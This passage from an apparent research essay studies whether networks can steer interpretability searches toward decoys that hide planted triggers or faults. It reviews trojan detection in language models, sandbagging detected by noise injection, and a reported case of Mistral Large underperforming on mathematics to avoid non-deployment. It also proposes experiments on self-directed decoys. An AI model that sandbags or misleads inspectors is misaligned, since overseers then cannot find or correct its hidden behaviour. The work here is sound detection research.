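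The test wrongly passed two evaluations. One used a sound attack but aimed it at the network's own predictions instead of the correct labels, so it sometimes turned a wrong prediction into a correct one. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing found more than 75% of them. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore always report how well random guessing does. Even the attack that broke the trapdoor defence did not fully pass their test, so a stronger attack may exist.

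For language models, the nearest equivalent is a planted trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition whose organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to reconstruct the remaining triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best run with GCG, a gradient-based prompt attack, found prompts that made the model produce the target strings almost perfectly, scoring 0.987 out of 1. But those prompts scored only 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for randomly sampled text.

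The search had found other prompts that worked as well as the real trigger. Nobody had designed the model to divert the search. An inspector who knew the real trigger and saw the search keep returning other prompts might wrongly suspect steering. A claim of steering therefore needs a comparison with unaltered networks.

Planted faults may also be too easy to find. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) calls finding them a "basic sanity check" for tools that interpret image classifiers. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) warns that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so real faults could be much harder to find.

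The biggest gap is that a decoy may protect one behaviour and leave the planted one exposed. Taylor and colleagues saw a similar case in their auditing game. One model hid its skill only on a set of hacking challenges. Fine-tuning it on other tasks did not bring that skill back, and the auditors judged the model honest. In a model that underperformed on many tasks, though, training on one task usually restored the others. So a planted target should resemble the behaviour the inspector is worried about as closely as possible.

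### Looking for a decoy

If a search returns a plausible answer, the inspector can see whether other routes lead to it.

The starting point is the easiest thing to vary. If 1,000 independent starts all end at the same answer, any other answer probably attracts fewer than 0.3% of starts (roughly three divided by the number of starts, at 95% confidence). This holds only for starts drawn in the same way. Gradient Slingshots captures every search that starts from the usual noise, so the inspector also needs starts that an engineer would not have expected, such as photographs or noise with a different average. Silent units, which respond to any unusually strong activation, would still work against these starts.

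A gradient-free search helps when the decoy is a ripple that changes the slopes but barely changes the score. If the decoy is a real hill, the search can climb it too, as SPSA did with Shan and colleagues' trapdoors. Gradient-free searches also take much more computation in high dimensions, so their failure proves little.

Results from another network are harder for the inspected network to influence. An inspector can search a separately trained network, or a copy of the suspect network without the suspicious part, as with CrossMax, and then try the results on the suspect network. Either method works only for weaknesses that the two networks share, and a classifier with trapdoors shared few with its cleaned copy. For internal features, ordinary photographs are often a better independent check, because unit 40 in one network need not correspond to unit 40 in another.

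Small random changes to the weights might disrupt whatever is doing the misleading before they damage anything else. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this on language models that were underperforming on purpose. They added noise at 100 strengths, repeated this with five random seeds, and divided the best score by the score without noise:

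improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

Because the ratio keeps the best of about 500 scores, it is usually slightly above 1 even for a model with no hidden ability. In the main tests, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for these models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models instructed to do badly. It was 3.1 and 5.0 for two password-locked models. In the most realistic case, Mistral Large was given a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It got only two thirds of 30 problems right, but two of its noisy copies got all 30.

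Taylor and colleagues had much less success with the models from their auditing game. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was hiding its skill and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't. Scores often rose even after the password had unlocked the skill. Their red team had trained one of these models to closely imitate a weaker model's answers, which may have made its concealment harder to disrupt than concealment produced by a prompt.

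Both teams measured test scores, not where a search ends. To look for a decoy, an inspector could repeat the search on several noisy copies of the network. It would be suspicious if the visualization changed completely while the unit's response to photographs stayed the same. The inspector would need to run the same test on unaltered networks for comparison, because their visualizations may be fragile too. A broad, smooth decoy could survive the noise, and an engineer could train a decoy to do so.

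### Telling the origins apart

If these tests reveal a misleading landscape, the inspector will want to know where it came from. A decoy built by an engineer calls for an investigation of people, a by-product calls for a change in training, and a landscape the network shaped for its own ends would be evidence about its aims. The table lists the results to expect from each origin.

| What to observe | Engineered | By-product | Self-directed |
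|---|---|---|---|
| When it appears | During training with an extra loss term or unusual data | Often soon after the probe's results start to affect training | Only once the network can represent the probe and has an aim to protect |
| What it protects | Whatever the engineer chose | Most things the probe looks for, without much selection | Behaviours that serve the network's aim |
| What the decoy contains | Often a specific picture or phrase | Usually nothing recognizable | Something that would reassure this inspector |
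| What happens when the probe changes | The decoy stays as it was until someone retrains the network | The effect adapts only after training on the new probe | The effect adapts once the network learns of the change |

The engineered and by-product columns are based mainly on networks that people have built or studied. The self-directed column is inference, because nobody has a confirmed example to check it against.

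Timing is useful only if developers save the weights often enough, as Pan did to follow the collapse of FGSM training. Selectivity and content are weaker evidence, because an engineer can choose any target and any decoy. If an AI agent wrote the code that planted the decoy, the altered network would match the engineered column exactly, and developers could tell the difference only from records of who changed the training.

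The clearest way to separate these explanations is to change the inspection method. Developers could replace their visualization method, train on none of the new method's results, and mention it only in documents that the network reads. There is no reason to expect an engineered decoy or a by-product to adapt to the new method. If the landscape did adapt in a way that protected the same behaviour, it would be much more credible that the network was steering the landscape itself.

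### An experiment that researchers could run now

Training on FGSM produced masking, but nobody seems to have tried the same thing with feature visualization. Bareeva and colleagues' weapon detector is a good starting point. It learned from mislabelled data to classify assault rifles as harmless, and before any manipulation, an inspector could see this fault in the visualization of the rifle feature.

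The experiment continues training this detector in rounds. In each round, the researchers visualize the feature that responds most strongly to photographs of rifles. If a separate model detects a weapon in the resulting picture, they label it "weapon" and add it to the training data. The rifle photographs keep their wrong label, so the ordinary loss still favors misclassifying them. The network can reduce its loss on the new pictures by changing how it responds to synthetic images, and this may change what the next visualization shows, even though nothing in the loss specifies a decoy.

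There would be four groups of 30 networks:

- The test group trains on pictures from its own current visualizations.
- The control group trains on the same number of pictures, all made from a frozen copy of the original detector. These networks can't influence which pictures they receive.
- A group with engineered decoys, made with Gradient Slingshots, shows whether the inspectors can recognize steering at all.
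- A group trained with correct labels shows how often they see steering where there is none.

The inspectors should not know which network belongs to which group. Before they could use fine-tuning, the auditors in the auditing game classified only one model in five correctly and accused all three honest ones. Taylor and colleagues also warn that methods that seem to work once everyone knows the answers might not have worked during the game.

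A network would count as steered if it still classifies rifles as harmless, most searches from independent starting points end at the same recognizable picture of something other than a weapon, and the feature does not respond to photographs of that thing. The last condition is needed because a feature that did respond to those photographs might have changed its function. If the searches instead end in noise or unrelated pictures, and a better search still reveals the rifle, the result is masking.

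If steering were much more common in the test group than in the control group, that would be the first good evidence that a network can learn a decoy without anyone designing it. An equally low rate in both groups would count against this, but only if the inspectors reliably found the engineered decoys. If none of the 30 test networks developed a decoy, the true rate under these conditions would probably be below 10%.

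Halfway through the experiment, the researchers could switch half of the networks in the test group to a visualization method with different starting noise. A by-product should gradually adapt to the new method in those networks and stay fitted to the old one in the rest. The experiment should be quick, since the detector takes only minutes to fine-tune.

This design can't test for self-directed steering, because a small image classifier has no way to represent the probe. A version with language models could. All the models would start with the same planted behaviour. One group would then train on documents that describe a particular trigger search in detail and explain that developers remove whatever it finds. A second group would train on documents about a different trigger search, and a control group on documents about unrelated software. No search results would enter the training. If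 self-directed steering were occurring, each of the first two groups should mislead the search described in its documents more than it misleads the other search. Equal results in all three groups would count against such steering, at least for models of that ability. Since trigger searches rarely recover the planted phrase even from ordinary models, the researchers should measure how often each search brings out the behaviour, not whether it finds the exact trigger.
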